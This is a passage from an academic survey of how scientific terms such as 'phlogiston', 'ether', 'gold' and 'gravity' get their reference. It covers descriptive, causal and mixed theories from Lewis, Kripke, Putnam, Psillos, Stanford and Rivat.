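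Papineau thinks that in doubtful cases there may be no right answer about whether a term refers. Physicists once took both caloric and electricity to be fluids that flow between bodies, and later rejected both fluids, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. He suspects that scientists kept the old word when they wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition, and declared that the old thing did not exist when they wanted to break with it. But electricity came nearer to its old description than caloric did. Electric charge is conserved, as a fluid would be, and currents in wires are moving charged particles. Rubbing two bodies together, by contrast, can go on producing heat, which would be impossible if heat were a conserved fluid. A descriptive theory can therefore explain at least part of the difference without appealing to how scientists wished to present themselves.

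Lewis held that a term does not refer when two candidates fit its theory equally well. If the detective's story is equally true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of Green, White and Scarlet, 'X' refers to neither Plum nor Green. The same applies when two near-realisers are equally near. Awkwardly, a term with one mediocre candidate may therefore refer while a term with two excellent candidates does not. If a further clause of the theory favours one of the two even slightly, the term refers to that one.

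Scientists also revise a theory after introducing its terms, and Lewis considered two ways to handle this. The first is to let the latest version of the theory define the terms, but then their meanings shift with every small correction, much as Feyerabend had claimed. The second is to let the original version define them. This keeps the meanings fixed, but the terms need near-realisers in order to refer as soon as anyone corrects the theory, and a historian would know more than a working physicist about what 'electron' means. Lewis thought that either position could be defended despite its drawbacks, and hoped for a position in between.

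### Why 'fire' does better

Nobody introduced the word 'fire' in a theory. But Lewis extended his method to ordinary words for mental states, which are also very old. He called it a myth that some genius had once invented these words to explain people's behaviour, but a good myth if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true. We can treat 'fire' in the same way and collect some common old beliefs about it:

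- Fire gives out heat and light.
- It consumes wood and leaves ash.
- It spreads to other fuel that it touches.
- It goes out when someone smothers it.
- It is an element.

Rapid oxidation satisfies the first four and fails only the last. If we add that the sun is a fire, rapid oxidation still satisfies four out of six, and no other candidate satisfies nearly as many. A red-hot iron bar gives out heat and light but leaves no ash, and cutting off the air would not stop the nuclear fusion in the sun.

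This list can fairly include many visible effects of fire, because people used 'fire' for something whose behaviour they could watch. Their descriptions of it, such as 'A fire goes out when someone smothers it', were therefore bound to be largely true. The phlogiston chemists also knew that candles go out in closed jars, but 'A candle goes out in a closed jar' is not a statement about phlogiston, and they could accept it without believing that phlogiston existed. Chemists introduced 'phlogiston' as the name of a supposed cause, and if that supposition was wrong, little else they said about phlogiston could be right.

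The weights may also differ between speakers, which would explain why 'fire' refers more securely when a cook shouts that the kitchen is on fire than when Aristotle lists fire as an element.

### Ignorance and error

Kripke's 1970 lectures persuaded many philosophers that descriptions do not usually determine what a name refers to. One argument is that Aristotle might never have taught Alexander, so 'Aristotle' cannot simply mean 'the teacher of Alexander'. The MIT lecture notes *Naming & Necessity, Lecture Two* explain that Searle's cluster of descriptions does not avoid the problem, because Aristotle might have done very few of the things for which he is famous. But a description can fix a name's referent without giving its meaning. 'Jack the Ripper' names whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888, although that man might have chosen not to commit them.

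Kripke's arguments from ignorance and error apply even to descriptions that only fix the referent. Many people know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a physicist. That description fits thousands of people, yet when someone who knows only this asks whether Feynman is dead, the question is still about Feynman.

The best-known argument from error concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of him know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, roughly that no consistent set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it. The description 'the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic' would then fit Schmidt. *Kripke against descriptivism*, a lecture handout, sets out the argument in two premises. If the descriptive theory is true, people in this story who say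 'Gödel' are referring to Schmidt. But they are referring to Gödel, so the theory is false. The second premise rests on a judgement about the case, and Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses a claim by Machery and colleagues that speakers in Hong Kong judge it differently.

Descriptivists can answer that their critics underestimate what speakers know. Someone who cannot tell gold from pyrites may still associate 'gold' with the description 'whatever the experts call gold', and someone who knows nothing true about Gödel may mean the man whom other people call 'Gödel'. Neither description fits the wrong thing, because experts don't call pyrites 'gold' and nobody called Schmidt 'Gödel', even if he found the proof.

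Deference answers the argument from ignorance fairly well, provided that some people can identify the referent without deferring to anyone else. If every user of 'gold' meant only what the others meant by it, the word would refer to nothing. Deference helps much less when the experts are wrong. Stahl and his followers were the experts on phlogiston, and the ancients who took fire for an element included the best-informed people of their time, so neither group had anyone better to defer to.

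The description can instead include a causal link. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* says that Lewis's kind of theory may contain the claim 'Aristotle stands at the causal origin of our use of the name "Aristotle"'. In the Gödel story, the causal origin of our use of 'Gödel' is presumably Gödel, so this version gives the answer Kripke wanted. But few speakers have thought about the causal origins of their words. The descriptivist has to say that they believe such things without having put them into words, and that the name refers to Gödel because of this belief rather than the causal link itself.

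### How a term can fail

The descriptive theory does best at explaining failure to refer. 'There is no phlogiston' is true, and anyone who has learned a little chemistry can understand it. This is hard to explain on Mill's view, because a name without a bearer would contribute nothing to the sentence. On Lewis's view, the sentence means that nothing does what the chemists said phlogiston does, or comes close enough to doing it. Kripke acknowledged that a full presentation of his view would have to cover existence statements and empty names, but he left them out of *Naming and Necessity*.

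The descriptive theory also fits the way scientists introduce many new terms. Papineau's examples are 'neutrino', 'positron' and 'quark', which name particles that physicists described before any experiment had directly revealed them. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed a light, uncharged particle to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay, and physicists soon called it the neutrino. Until they detected one in 1956, they had only the description. If nothing had come close to fitting it, 'neutrino' would have failed to refer, just as 'phlogiston' did.

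## Reference by causal history

Someone who knows almost nothing about Richard Feynman can still refer to him, and Kripke explained this by the history of the name. Feynman's parents named him and used the name with their friends, who used it with others, until it reached a stranger who could not tell Feynman from another famous physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. The stranger refers to Feynman because the name reached him through that chain, whatever he believes about Feynman. This account is called the causal theory of reference. Kripke preferred to call it a better picture than the descriptive one, since he had not stated exact conditions for reference and suspected that nobody ever would.

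### Fixing a referent and passing it on

On this theory, someone first gives a thing its name, either by pointing to it or by describing it, in what Kripke called an initial baptism. Other people then pick up the name, and each of them must intend to use it for whatever the person they heard it from used it for. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not have this intention, so the aardvark's name does not refer to the emperor, even though it came from him. Kripke thought that something similar might explain why 'Santa Claus', which goes back to a real saint, no longer refers to him when children use it.

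A name's reference depends on the actual chain through which the speaker acquired it, not the chain the speaker remembers. Suppose a man learns the name 'Cicero' from people discussing the Roman orator. Years later he wrongly believes that he got it from Jones, who has never heard of the orator and uses 'Cicero' for a German spy. Kripke held that the man is still talking about the orator. If the man's word referred to whoever fits the description 'the person Jones calls Cicero', he would now be talking about the spy.

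Not every causal chain is sufficient for reference. Kripke imagined a teacher who tells a class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle. The teacher made this up and used his neighbour's name because it was the first to occur to him. A chain runs from the pupils back to the neighbour, but Kripke was unsure whether the pupils had acquired a false belief about the neighbour.

The single baptism is also a simplification. Michael Devitt's *Reference*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), points out that people usually keep applying a name to its bearer, face to face, long after the baptism. Each such use ties the name to its bearer again, which Devitt calls multiple grounding. This helps explain how names can change their referents. 'Madagascar' once named part of the African mainland, until Europeans mistakenly began to use it for the island. If only the first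 baptism counted, it would still name part of the mainland.

### Rigid designation

Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it designates the same object in every possible world in which that object exists. A possible world is a way things might have been. In 1970 'Nixon' and 'the President of the United States in 1970' designated the same man, but only 'Nixon' is a rigid designator. If Hubert Humphrey had won the 1968 election, he would have been the President in 1970, but he would not have been Nixon.

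A rigid term can still get its referent from a description. Suppose someone defines a metre as the length of a certain stick, S, at noon on a certain day. If somebody had heated the stick that morning, it would have been longer than a metre at noon. So 'one metre' does not mean 'the length of S at noon'. The definition uses the stick to pick out a length, and the term stands for that length in every possible world, including worlds where the stick is longer.

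Kripke held that natural kind terms are rigid too. If gold is the element with atomic number 79, then nothing with another atomic number could have been gold, however yellow and heavy it was. Chemists and physicists had to discover gold's atomic number, since nobody could have known it just by thinking about the word 'gold'. On Kripke's view, they learned the nature of the stuff people had been calling gold for thousands of years.

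### Gold that is not yellow

Kripke explained how 'gold' got its referent by imagining a baptism, which he admitted was artificial. Someone points to a collection of items and says that gold is the substance found in all of them, or almost all. From then on, the word applies to anything made of the same substance. 'Almost all' allows the collection to include a lump of iron pyrites, and people can later reject that lump as not really gold.

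Immanuel Kant gave "Gold is a yellow metal" as an example of something we can know just from the concept of gold. Kripke asked what would happen if gold were in fact blue and only looked yellow because of the air around the gold mines of South Africa and Russia. The newspapers would announce that gold was blue, not that there was no gold. A term can therefore keep its referent even when a belief that everyone used to recognise it proves false. Fitting such beliefs also isn't enough to make something the referent, since pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold.

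The same approach gives 'fire' a referent without relying on anything the ancients believed about it. Almost everything they pointed to as fire was burning wood, oil or houses. The exceptions were the sun, lightning and fireflies, which people could later exclude like the pyrites. On this account, an ancient Greek who called the sun a fire was wrong about the sun.

Samples do not always determine whether speakers revise a theory or eliminate its term. Kripke allowed that if the original samples of gold turned out to have little in common, people might say that there are two kinds of gold, or might drop the word. He also described a case in which the sample is uniform. Explorers name a new kind, K, because they think the items they have found have a characteristic that rules out every known kind. They are wrong about the characteristic, and the items belong to a familiar kind, L. We would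 then say that K does not exist. But if nobody had identified L before, we might say that K exists and that the explorers were wrong about its characteristic. The sample and the mistake are the same in both versions, so the difference comes from which kinds people already had words for.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H2O. In ordinary conditions nobody can tell XYZ from water. The people of Twin Earth speak English and call it 'water'.

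Putnam then moved the case back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and a second Oscar on Twin Earth has exactly the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs. Putnam argued that the first Oscar's word 'water' refers to H2O and the second's to XYZ. If he was right, what is in a speaker's head does not determine what their words refer to.

Putnam explained this by arguing that when people point to a glass and say 'This is water', they mean that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. They also assume that the glass holds the same liquid that other people call water, and they withdraw the remark if it turns out to be gin. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take an indefinite amount of research. An English traveller to Twin Earth in 1750 would have been mistaken in calling XYZ 'water', and by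 1850 he could have discovered his mistake without any change in what 'water' meant.

The 'gold' and Twin Earth examples involve false beliefs in different ways. In Kripke's example, people have a false belief about the substance they named, but the word still refers to it. In Putnam's, the Oscars may have only true beliefs about their own liquids, but these beliefs fit both liquids equally well. It is the traveller who has a false belief, about a new sample, and that belief is false only because something other than his beliefs had already determined what 'water' referred to.

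Deference to experts, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour, explains why his word 'elm' referred to elms although he could not tell an elm from a beech. But it cannot explain what the Oscars' words referred to, because in 1750 neither planet had experts to defer to. A better reply for the descriptivist is that each Oscar associates 'water' with the description 'the liquid in the lakes around here'. 'Here' picks out a different place for each of them, so the same description fits H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The story shows that general descriptions do not fix the referent, but it does not rule out descriptions that mention the speaker's surroundings.

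### How the theory answers Kuhn

The argument for incommensurability assumes that a theory fixes the meaning of its terms and that this meaning determines what they refer to. The causal theory rejects these two premises together. Stahl's followers and Lavoisier gave incompatible descriptions of metals, but they had all learned the word 'metal' from people who applied it to iron, tin and lead, and they meant to go on using it for the same stuff. So they could contradict each other about metals. Similarly, Kripke said that a biologist who denies that whales are fish is correcting a mistake rather than using a new concept of fish.

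A term can still refer when much of the description attached to it is false. *Realism, Reference & Perspective* (Hoefer and Martí, 2020) gives the example of Megalosaurus. Early researchers thought it was an amphibious animal that walked on four legs and grew up to 22 metres long. Later researchers found that it lived on land, walked on its hind legs and reached about 6 metres. They had the bones, and nobody concluded that Megalosaurus had never existed.

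The causal theory works best for words that name things people can point to, such as bones and metals. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, argues that its success with these words is enough to answer Kuhn and Feyerabend. If even some terms keep their referents, rival scientists have something to disagree about.

Putnam also wanted to show that theoretical terms can still refer to the same things when theories change. In a 1978 discussion that Hoefer and Martí quote, he considered what the physicist Niels Bohr meant by 'electron' in his early theory of the atom, which physicists later abandoned. If Bohr was not referring to what we call electrons, then by present theory he was not referring to anything, because there is nothing else he could have meant. Future physicists could say in the same way that our word 'electron' does not refer to anything.

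To avoid this, Putnam proposed a principle of the benefit of the doubt. As Hao reports it, when speakers pick out a referent by a description that fits nothing because they have some facts wrong, we should assume they would accept reasonable reformulations of the description. Bohr later revised his account of electrons, so we should count him as having referred to them from the start.

### Whether reference becomes too easy

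Critics of the causal theory reply that it gives theoretical terms referents too generously. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists introduce a theoretical term as a name for whatever causes certain effects.
2. The term then refers to whatever does cause those effects, however wrong the scientists are about it.
3. Chemists introduced 'phlogiston' as a name for whatever causes combustion.
4. Oxygen causes combustion.
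5. So 'phlogiston' refers to oxygen, and Lavoisier was wrong to deny that phlogiston existed.

Nearly every effect that scientists try to explain has some cause. So if the argument is sound, almost no theoretical term could fail to refer. This would not help scientific realists. They want to say that a theory's success gives us reason to believe in the things it describes, but a term would refer whether its theory succeeded or not.

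The third and fourth steps are both doubtful. Stahl introduced 'phlogiston' for something in the fuel that escapes when the fuel burns, not for whatever causes combustion. And combustion needs fuel and heat as well as oxygen, so 'whatever causes combustion' does not single out oxygen. But these are faults in the example. A causal theorist still has to address how much a description may get wrong before a term fails to refer.

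Putnam denied that his view implies that 'phlogiston' refers to oxygen. According to Hao, he said explicitly that it does not, even if we give Stahl's followers the benefit of the doubt. Changing their description to fit oxygen would be unreasonable because it was not even approximately true of oxygen, whereas Bohr's description of electrons was approximately true of them.

Hao objects that Putnam gives no test for telling a reasonable reformulation from an unreasonable one. Putnam distinguishes misdescribing something from describing nothing at all, but this only names the difference he needs to explain. The theory's success cannot be the test, since the phlogiston theory was successful too. The speaker's willingness to revise cannot be the test either. Bohr was willing, but so was Priestley, who ended by identifying phlogiston with inflammable air (hydrogen), and few people conclude that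 'phlogiston' had referred to hydrogen all along.

Hao also doubts that 'whatever causes this' is enough to name anything, and adapts an example from the philosopher Berent Enç. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed one morning and names whatever did it 'Snowwhite'. The next morning he finds a broken teacup. Unless he has learned something about the culprit, say from tooth marks or footprints, he has no grounds for saying whether Snowwhite broke the cup. Hao concludes that Smith cannot yet refer to the culprit. But the example may show only that Smith lacks evidence. Detectives in 1888 could wonder whether a particular man, Jack the Ripper, had committed another murder, even if they had no idea how to find out.

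### Which kind a sample names

Pointing alone does not settle which kind a new word names. A Siberian tiger is also a tiger, a feline, a mammal and an animal, so if somebody points to one and introduces a word for 'that kind of thing', the word could name any of these kinds. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for 'as', because the question is whether the person named the animal as a tiger, as a mammal or as something else. Pointing to more tigers helps only a little. Adding a Bengal tiger rules out 'Siberian tiger', but 'mammal' remains possible however many tigers are added, because all tigers are mammals.

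Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded in 1987 that whoever introduces a name must have some general category in mind, such as 'animal'. Raatikainen stresses that this concedes little to the descriptive theory, because 'animal' does not identify any particular thing and people who pick up the name later do not even need to know the category.

For kind terms, the category has to be narrower. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher offered a repair in 2000. As Hao explains it, the person who introduces the term must associate it with a description that settles which of the sample's kinds the term names. The description can mention properties that members of the kind merely happen to have in the circumstances, so the person need not know the kind's inner nature. Someone could have named gold as the substance that makes these particular lumps heavy, yellow and slow to tarnish, long before anyone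 knew about protons. That description rules out metal in general, since iron is a metal and does not make things yellow.

The repair creates a new problem, because a description that helps fix the referent can also be false. Suppose that an ancient natural philosopher pointed to his hearth and used 'fire' to name the element he saw there. Fire is not an element, so nothing fit his description. Raatikainen says that when people are looking at the thing they name, the baptism can succeed even if a description they add is false of it. On this view, 'fire' still refers. But a description that may be false of every candidate kind cannot determine which kind the term refers to, so something else in the philosopher's mind must have determined it, perhaps the thought of whatever was burning his logs.

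The qua problem also weakens Putnam's case against Kuhn's claim that chemists before the 1780s used 'water' only for liquid H2O. Pointing to a glass of water cannot show that Kuhn was wrong, because the sample is both H2O and liquid H2O. Putnam's phrase 'the same liquid', taken strictly, excludes ice. If chemists of the time did treat being liquid as part of the kind they were naming, then the causal theory also implies that their word 'water' referred only to liquid H2O.

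### Neptune and Vulcan

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet could explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Observers in Berlin looked where he told them to and found Neptune within a degree of the spot. For Kripke, 'Neptune' is a good example of a name whose referent a description fixed, roughly 'the planet that causes these irregularities in the orbit of Uranus'. (In fact the name dates from just after the sighting, but it could easily have come before.)

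Le Verrier tried again in 1859. Mercury's closest point to the sun was shifting a little faster than Newton's theory predicted, and he suggested that some unseen matter, perhaps a planet, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein explained the shift with his general theory of relativity, without any extra planet.

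Astronomers introduced 'Vulcan' as a name for a planet that causes the shift in Mercury's orbit. There is no such planet, so the name does not refer. If they had introduced it for whatever causes the shift, it would refer to the curvature of space and time around the sun, and nobody thinks that it does. Including 'planet' in the description therefore makes it possible for the name to fail to refer, which the critics say the causal theory cannot do. 'Planet' is also the sort of general category that Devitt and Sterelny asked for.

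Some mistakes in a theory do not stop its terms from referring. Le Verrier overestimated Neptune's distance from the sun by about a fifth, but 'Neptune' would have referred to the same planet even if he had named it from his calculations alone. An error about the planet's distance is plainly smaller than an error about whether it exists. Most theoretical terms are harder to judge, because scientists get several things partly wrong at once.

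### Defences of the causal theory

Raatikainen thinks the objection about 'phlogiston' is aimed at a theory nobody held. In Kripke's picture, the causal chain links earlier users of a word to later ones. It need not link the referent to the person who introduced the word, and the theory never included the claim that a word refers to whatever caused people to start using it. People can even name numbers, which cause nothing, as long as they can describe them.

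When the first users of a term have no sample to point to, a description can fix its referent. If nothing fits the description, the term is empty from the beginning. Raatikainen suggests that 'phlogiston' meant something like 'the substance emitted in combustion', and compares it with 'Jack the Ripper'. If each of the Whitechapel murders had had a different culprit, we could conclude that Jack the Ripper never existed. Likewise, we can conclude that there was no phlogiston.

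This is faithful to Kripke, who always allowed baptism by description, and it gives the right answer for both 'phlogiston' and 'Vulcan'. But it means the causal theory differs little from a descriptive theory on whether a newly introduced theoretical term refers. If Dalton's description of atoms as indivisible helped to fix the referent of 'atom', the term failed to refer, just as it would on a strict descriptive theory. The causal theory adds only that once a term has a referent, later speakers can change almost all their beliefs about that referent and still refer to it.

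Hoefer and Martí treat naming as a gradual process, not something that happens on one occasion. In their account, a community gradually acquires "epistemic handles" on a thing, such as instruments that detect it, methods of producing it and agreed ways of finding out more about it. When scientists have enough such handles and agree about them, the practice of referring to the thing is established, and they can drop the description they began with.

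The neutrino fits this account well. By the late 1950s physicists treated having no mass as one of its defining properties. In 1998 they found that neutrinos do have mass, and nobody suggested that neutrinos did not exist. Physicists had been detecting the particles for forty years, so they did not need the description to identify what they were talking about.

By contrast, 'phlogiston' never came to refer, on Hoefer and Martí's account. The original description fitted nothing, so the word had no referent at first, though it could have acquired one later. Chemists seemed to have some ways of identifying phlogiston, but these did not hold up as the experiments improved, and no practice of using the word to refer to anything was ever established. Hoefer and Martí accept that if chemists had kept the word and decided that burning things take phlogiston in from the air, 'phlogiston' might now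 be our name for oxygen.

People who use a term may therefore be unable to tell whether it refers, since that depends on what their instruments and procedures are connected to. Hoefer and Martí find this no stranger than the fact that people cannot tell by introspection whether they know something or only believe it.

Hoefer and Martí's account is more realistic than one based on a single baptism, but it is hard to say when a handle is genuine. The phlogiston chemists could reliably turn a calx back into metal with hot charcoal, a procedure that transfers both oxygen and electrons. Hoefer and Martí must explain why this procedure did not connect 'phlogiston' to oxygen or to electrons, when cloud chambers and cathode ray tubes did connect 'electron' to electrons. The obvious reason is that what the chemists said about phlogiston was too far from the truth about either, but this makes reference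 depend on description again.

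## Mixed accounts: a causal link and a description that must hold

When nobody has a sample to point to, causal theorists let a description fix the referent of a theoretical term. Mixed accounts always require a description. On these accounts, a theoretical term refers to something only if that thing both causes the phenomena that scientists introduced the term to explain and fits their theory's description of how it causes them. Philosophers also call this view causal descriptivism.

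### From Enç to Psillos

Berent Enç argued in 1976 that people cannot name an unseen cause without some idea of what it is like. Stathis Psillos generalised Enç's ideas in *Scientific Realism* (1999), proposing that a kind term refers to a kind when the information people associate with the term comes from the properties that make the kind what it is. People know water, for example, as a colourless liquid that quenches thirst and boils at 100°C. Water has these features because it is H2O, so the information comes from its chemical make-up.

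A causal link alone does not exclude oxygen as the referent of 'phlogiston'. Stahl's followers knew that a candle goes out in a closed jar, and they knew it because of how oxygen behaves. Mixed accounts therefore also require that what the followers said about phlogiston be true of its referent.

Robert Nola complained in 1980 that on the causal theory "theory seems to play no role" when scientists name something unobservable. On his own account, as Hao reports it, scientists who name a kind T believe that everything of that kind has a certain power, which in certain circumstances causes the phenomena they have observed. Their theory specifies the power. Nola saw the odd consequence that if T is by definition whatever has the power, scientists can know that T has it without doing an experiment.

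Frederick Kroon discussed the same difficulty in 1985 as a problem for what he called the full causal theory of reference. *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat 2025) uses Kroon's phrase for the view that people need causal contact with a thing both to name it and to pass the name on. Kripke's own view was weaker than this. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey 1992) added that purely causal theories don't account for the scientific purpose of introducing new theoretical terms. Cummiskey allowed the first description of a thing to be rough, so long as later scientists successfully develop it.

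### Psillos's three conditions

Psillos (2012), in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms*, again defended a mixed account. Rivat reconstructs Psillos's view as three conditions that a thing must meet to be the referent of a theoretical term:

1. **Causal link.** Scientists introduce or use the term to pick out a cause of some observed phenomena, and the thing is such a cause.
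2. **Satisfaction.** The thing fits the core causal description that the theory associates with the term.
3. **Tracking.** This description captures the properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is, and that the theory needs in order to explain the phenomena.

The core causal description covers whatever must be true of a thing for it to play the causal role that the theory gives it. Some of Stahl's followers thought that phlogiston had levity, but a substance of ordinary weight could also escape from burning wood. Levity would therefore not belong to the core, unless chemists also wanted phlogiston to explain why metals gain weight when roasted.

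Oxygen meets the causal link condition because it is among the causes of burning, but it does not fit the core description of phlogiston. Phlogiston was supposed to cause burning by leaving the fuel, and Psillos counts this release as part of the core. Oxygen combines with the fuel instead, so 'phlogiston' does not refer to it. The term does not refer to the vapours of burning wood or to electrons either, since neither leaves both a burning log and a roasting metal.

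Lewis would have counted how many of the chemists' beliefs about phlogiston each candidate satisfies, but the count depends on how one divides up the beliefs. Psillos instead requires a candidate to satisfy all the beliefs required for the explanation of burning. This is an improvement if people can tell which beliefs those are.

### How much the description should include

Psillos recognised that deciding how much the description should include is a serious problem for his account. With too much detail, nothing fits it, as with 'a substance that escapes from fuel, has levity and combines with calx to make metal'. With too little, too many things do, since 'something that passes between a burning body and its surroundings' fits oxygen, smoke and heat.

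Psillos answered in 2012 that scientists generally take care to associate enough descriptions with a term to pick out one referent, but not so many that a later theory could no longer be about the same thing. Hao doubts that scientists are this careful, and cites the early physicists who firmly associated a definite position and momentum with electrons. Psillos also relaxed his tracking condition in 2012, so that the description had to capture only "stable identifying properties" that help explain the phenomena, rather than what makes something the kind of thing it is. Rivat objects that Psillos says little about what makes a property stable. A property needed for an explanation may not be stable, because scientists sometimes find they can derive the same predictions without an assumption that had seemed essential.

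Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, denies that a fixed boundary separates the descriptions that determine a term's referent from the rest. His example is the biological term 'homology'. In comparative biology, structures in two species are homologous if both species inherited them from the same structure in a common ancestor, as with a bat's wing and a human arm. Biologists who study how bodies develop also apply the word to repeated structures within one animal, such as the vertebrae of a spine. Both groups would agree that homologues are the building blocks of organisms, but the developmental biologists apply the word to more structures.

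Brigandt explains the difference by what each group uses the concept for. Comparative biologists want to infer from one species to another, and developmental biologists want to know why the same structure keeps appearing. He thinks the descriptions that matter to reference can vary with context, and even with the purposes of the philosopher studying the term. If he is right, there may be no single correct answer to how much of a description belongs to its core. A realist looking for continuity between two theories and a historian looking for what changed could then assign different referents to the same term from the older theory.

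### The luminiferous ether

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light waves needed a material to travel through, as sound waves need air. They called it the luminiferous, or light-bearing, ether. Physicists today do not think this material exists, and they describe light as a wave in the electromagnetic field.

In 1982 Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that a realist could let reference follow causal role and say that 'ether' had referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Psillos reaches the same conclusion through his core causal description. He thinks the ether's role was to be a dynamical structure that carries light waves, and that the field plays this role too. He leaves the physicists' false beliefs that the ether was material and worked mechanically out of the core. He wants this result because he accepts that 'ether' played a crucial part in the successes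 of the wave theories, and he wants terms that played such a part to refer.

Steven French objected in 2014 that the ether's mechanical nature and molecular constitution were among its essential properties, and that the field has neither. Rivat agrees and adds that without these properties the description no longer singles out a field, since something that carries light at a finite speed and holds its energy could also be a background of space and time containing photons. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, notes that on current physics even the field is a debatable candidate for what "ether" referred to, because it is contentious whether light waves travel in the field of modern quantum theory.

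Psillos also has to explain why he may drop 'mechanical' from the description of the ether but not 'released in burning' from the description of phlogiston. Without the release, the description would only require something involved in burning, and oxygen would fit it. His answer would be that phlogiston had to leave the fuel to play its role in burning, whereas a carrier of waves need not be mechanical. But physicists who believed in the ether thought that a carrier of waves did have to be mechanical.

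### Stanford's challenge

Kyle Stanford supports this point with the end of James Clerk Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873). Maxwell observed that energy takes time to pass from one body to another, and asked where it is in between. He could not conceive of energy existing in empty space, so he concluded that there had to be a "medium or substance" to hold it. Maxwell had therefore considered whether something immaterial could play the ether's role and denied that it could, so for him being material was part of the core description of the ether.

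Stanford finds the same mistake in biology. In 1892 August Weismann argued that the hereditary material in the nucleus must divide unequally as an embryo grows, because cells could not become different if each received the same material. Biologists now believe that most cells of a body carry the same hereditary material and differ in which parts of it are active. Lavoisier similarly said it was difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without caloric, a subtle fluid that pushes the particles of bodies apart.

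All three men tried to say which features a thing must have to play its causal role, and all three included one it did not need. Stanford concludes that people cannot rely on their own judgement about which descriptions belong to the core. A philosopher who knows present physics can choose a core for 'ether' that turns out to be true, but nobody could have chosen it with confidence in 1873. The same holds for terms that physicists use today.

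The resulting task, which Rivat calls Stanford's challenge, is to find a reliable way to tell whether a term refers while scientists still hold the theory. They can't consult the next theory, because nobody has it yet, and their own opinions may prove as mistaken as Maxwell's. Seeming essential to an explanation is not a reliable sign that a term refers either, since 'ether' seemed essential too.

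The challenge does not refute Psillos's conditions, because a term may meet them without anyone being able to tell. But realists want to use a theory's success as a reason to believe in particular things, and for that they need to know in advance which of the theory's terms refer.

### Gravity within its range

Rivat proposes that a term refers to something only if people can specify that thing within the range of conditions over which the theory makes accurate predictions. The range may concern distance, speed, temperature, density or anything else on which the predictions depend. Rivat adapts Psillos's requirements for reference accordingly. The cause must lie within this range, and the referent must fit the core causal description, which must be restricted to the range.

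Around 1910 Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and a few bounced back at large angles. Rutherford inferred that each atom has a small, massive, positively charged centre. His measurements limited how large and how light this nucleus could be, but his particles lacked the energy to reveal finer detail. According to Rivat, 'atomic nucleus' therefore referred to a compact charged body. Treating the nucleus as a point did not help to fix the referent, because no experiment could yet distinguish a point from a small ball.

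Galileo's 'heaviness' and Newton's 'gravity' are harder, because the two men seem to have described different things. In modern notation, Galileo's law of fall is

d²z/dt² = −g,

where z is the height of the body above the ground and g is a constant. On the reading that Rivat adopts, Galileo took heaviness to be an internal quality of bodies on earth. For Newton, gravity is a force between the body and the earth, and the acceleration it produces depends on the distance r from the earth's centre:

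g(r) = GM/r²,

where M is the earth's mass and G is a constant. Rivat points out that on Psillos's account 'heaviness' does not refer to Newton's force, because the force is not internal to the falling body. Newton's own term is in similar trouble, since Einstein's general relativity replaces a force acting instantly across a distance with the curvature of space and time. Rivat thinks that this makes reference too hard to achieve.

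A physicist who knew only Galileo's law could suspect that it would fail at great heights without knowing why. Rivat has the physicist write the law with unknown corrections:

d²z/dt² = −g(1 + a₁z/z₀ + a₂(z/z₀)² + …).

Here z₀ is an unknown height at which the law breaks down, and a₁ and a₂ are unknown numbers. When z is much smaller than z₀, the corrections are tiny, whatever causes them. Physicists call a law or theory "effective" when its statement includes the limits of its accuracy in this way.

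Newton's law supplies the missing values. If R is the earth's radius, a body at height z is R + z from the centre, and

GM/(R + z)² = g(1 − 2z/R + 3z²/R² − …), with g = GM/R².

So z₀ is the earth's radius, a₁ is −2 and a₂ is 3. At a height of 100 metres, the first correction is about three parts in 100,000. If the physicist had measured that shortfall and guessed that a₁ was about 1 in size, they would have estimated z₀ at about 3,200 kilometres, half the true radius. That estimate is close enough to show where Galileo's law can be trusted, and the physicist could have made it without knowing that the earth's size mattered.

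Newton's law instead needs corrections at short distances. The length that sets the limit is 2GM/c², where c is the speed of light, and for the earth it is about nine millimetres. At the earth's surface, this is only about 1.4 billionths of the distance to the centre. Rivat concludes that 'gravity' in Newton's law refers to a relation that varies in strength with distance and holds between slow, distant bodies of low density. The relation holds within that range whether its underlying cause is a force, curvature or something physicists have not yet thought of.

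Rivat defends 'heaviness' in a similar way. Galileo's and Newton's laws cover different ranges, so their descriptions, read literally, do not contradict each other. Near the ground, the force per unit of mass is practically constant and, if we leave the earth out of the description, can pass for a property of the falling body. Rivat admits that philosophers would still have to explain how a relation between two bodies can count as a property of one of them.

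'Ether' and 'phlogiston' do not refer on this account. Maxwell and others described the ether as having a fine molecular structure, at distances far too short for their experiments to reach. Phlogiston chemists had good evidence that burning involves an exchange of some substance, and Rivat thinks that a term such as 'principle of combustion' could have referred to that substance if they had left open which way it moved. But they said that it left the fuel, which their experiments could not establish.

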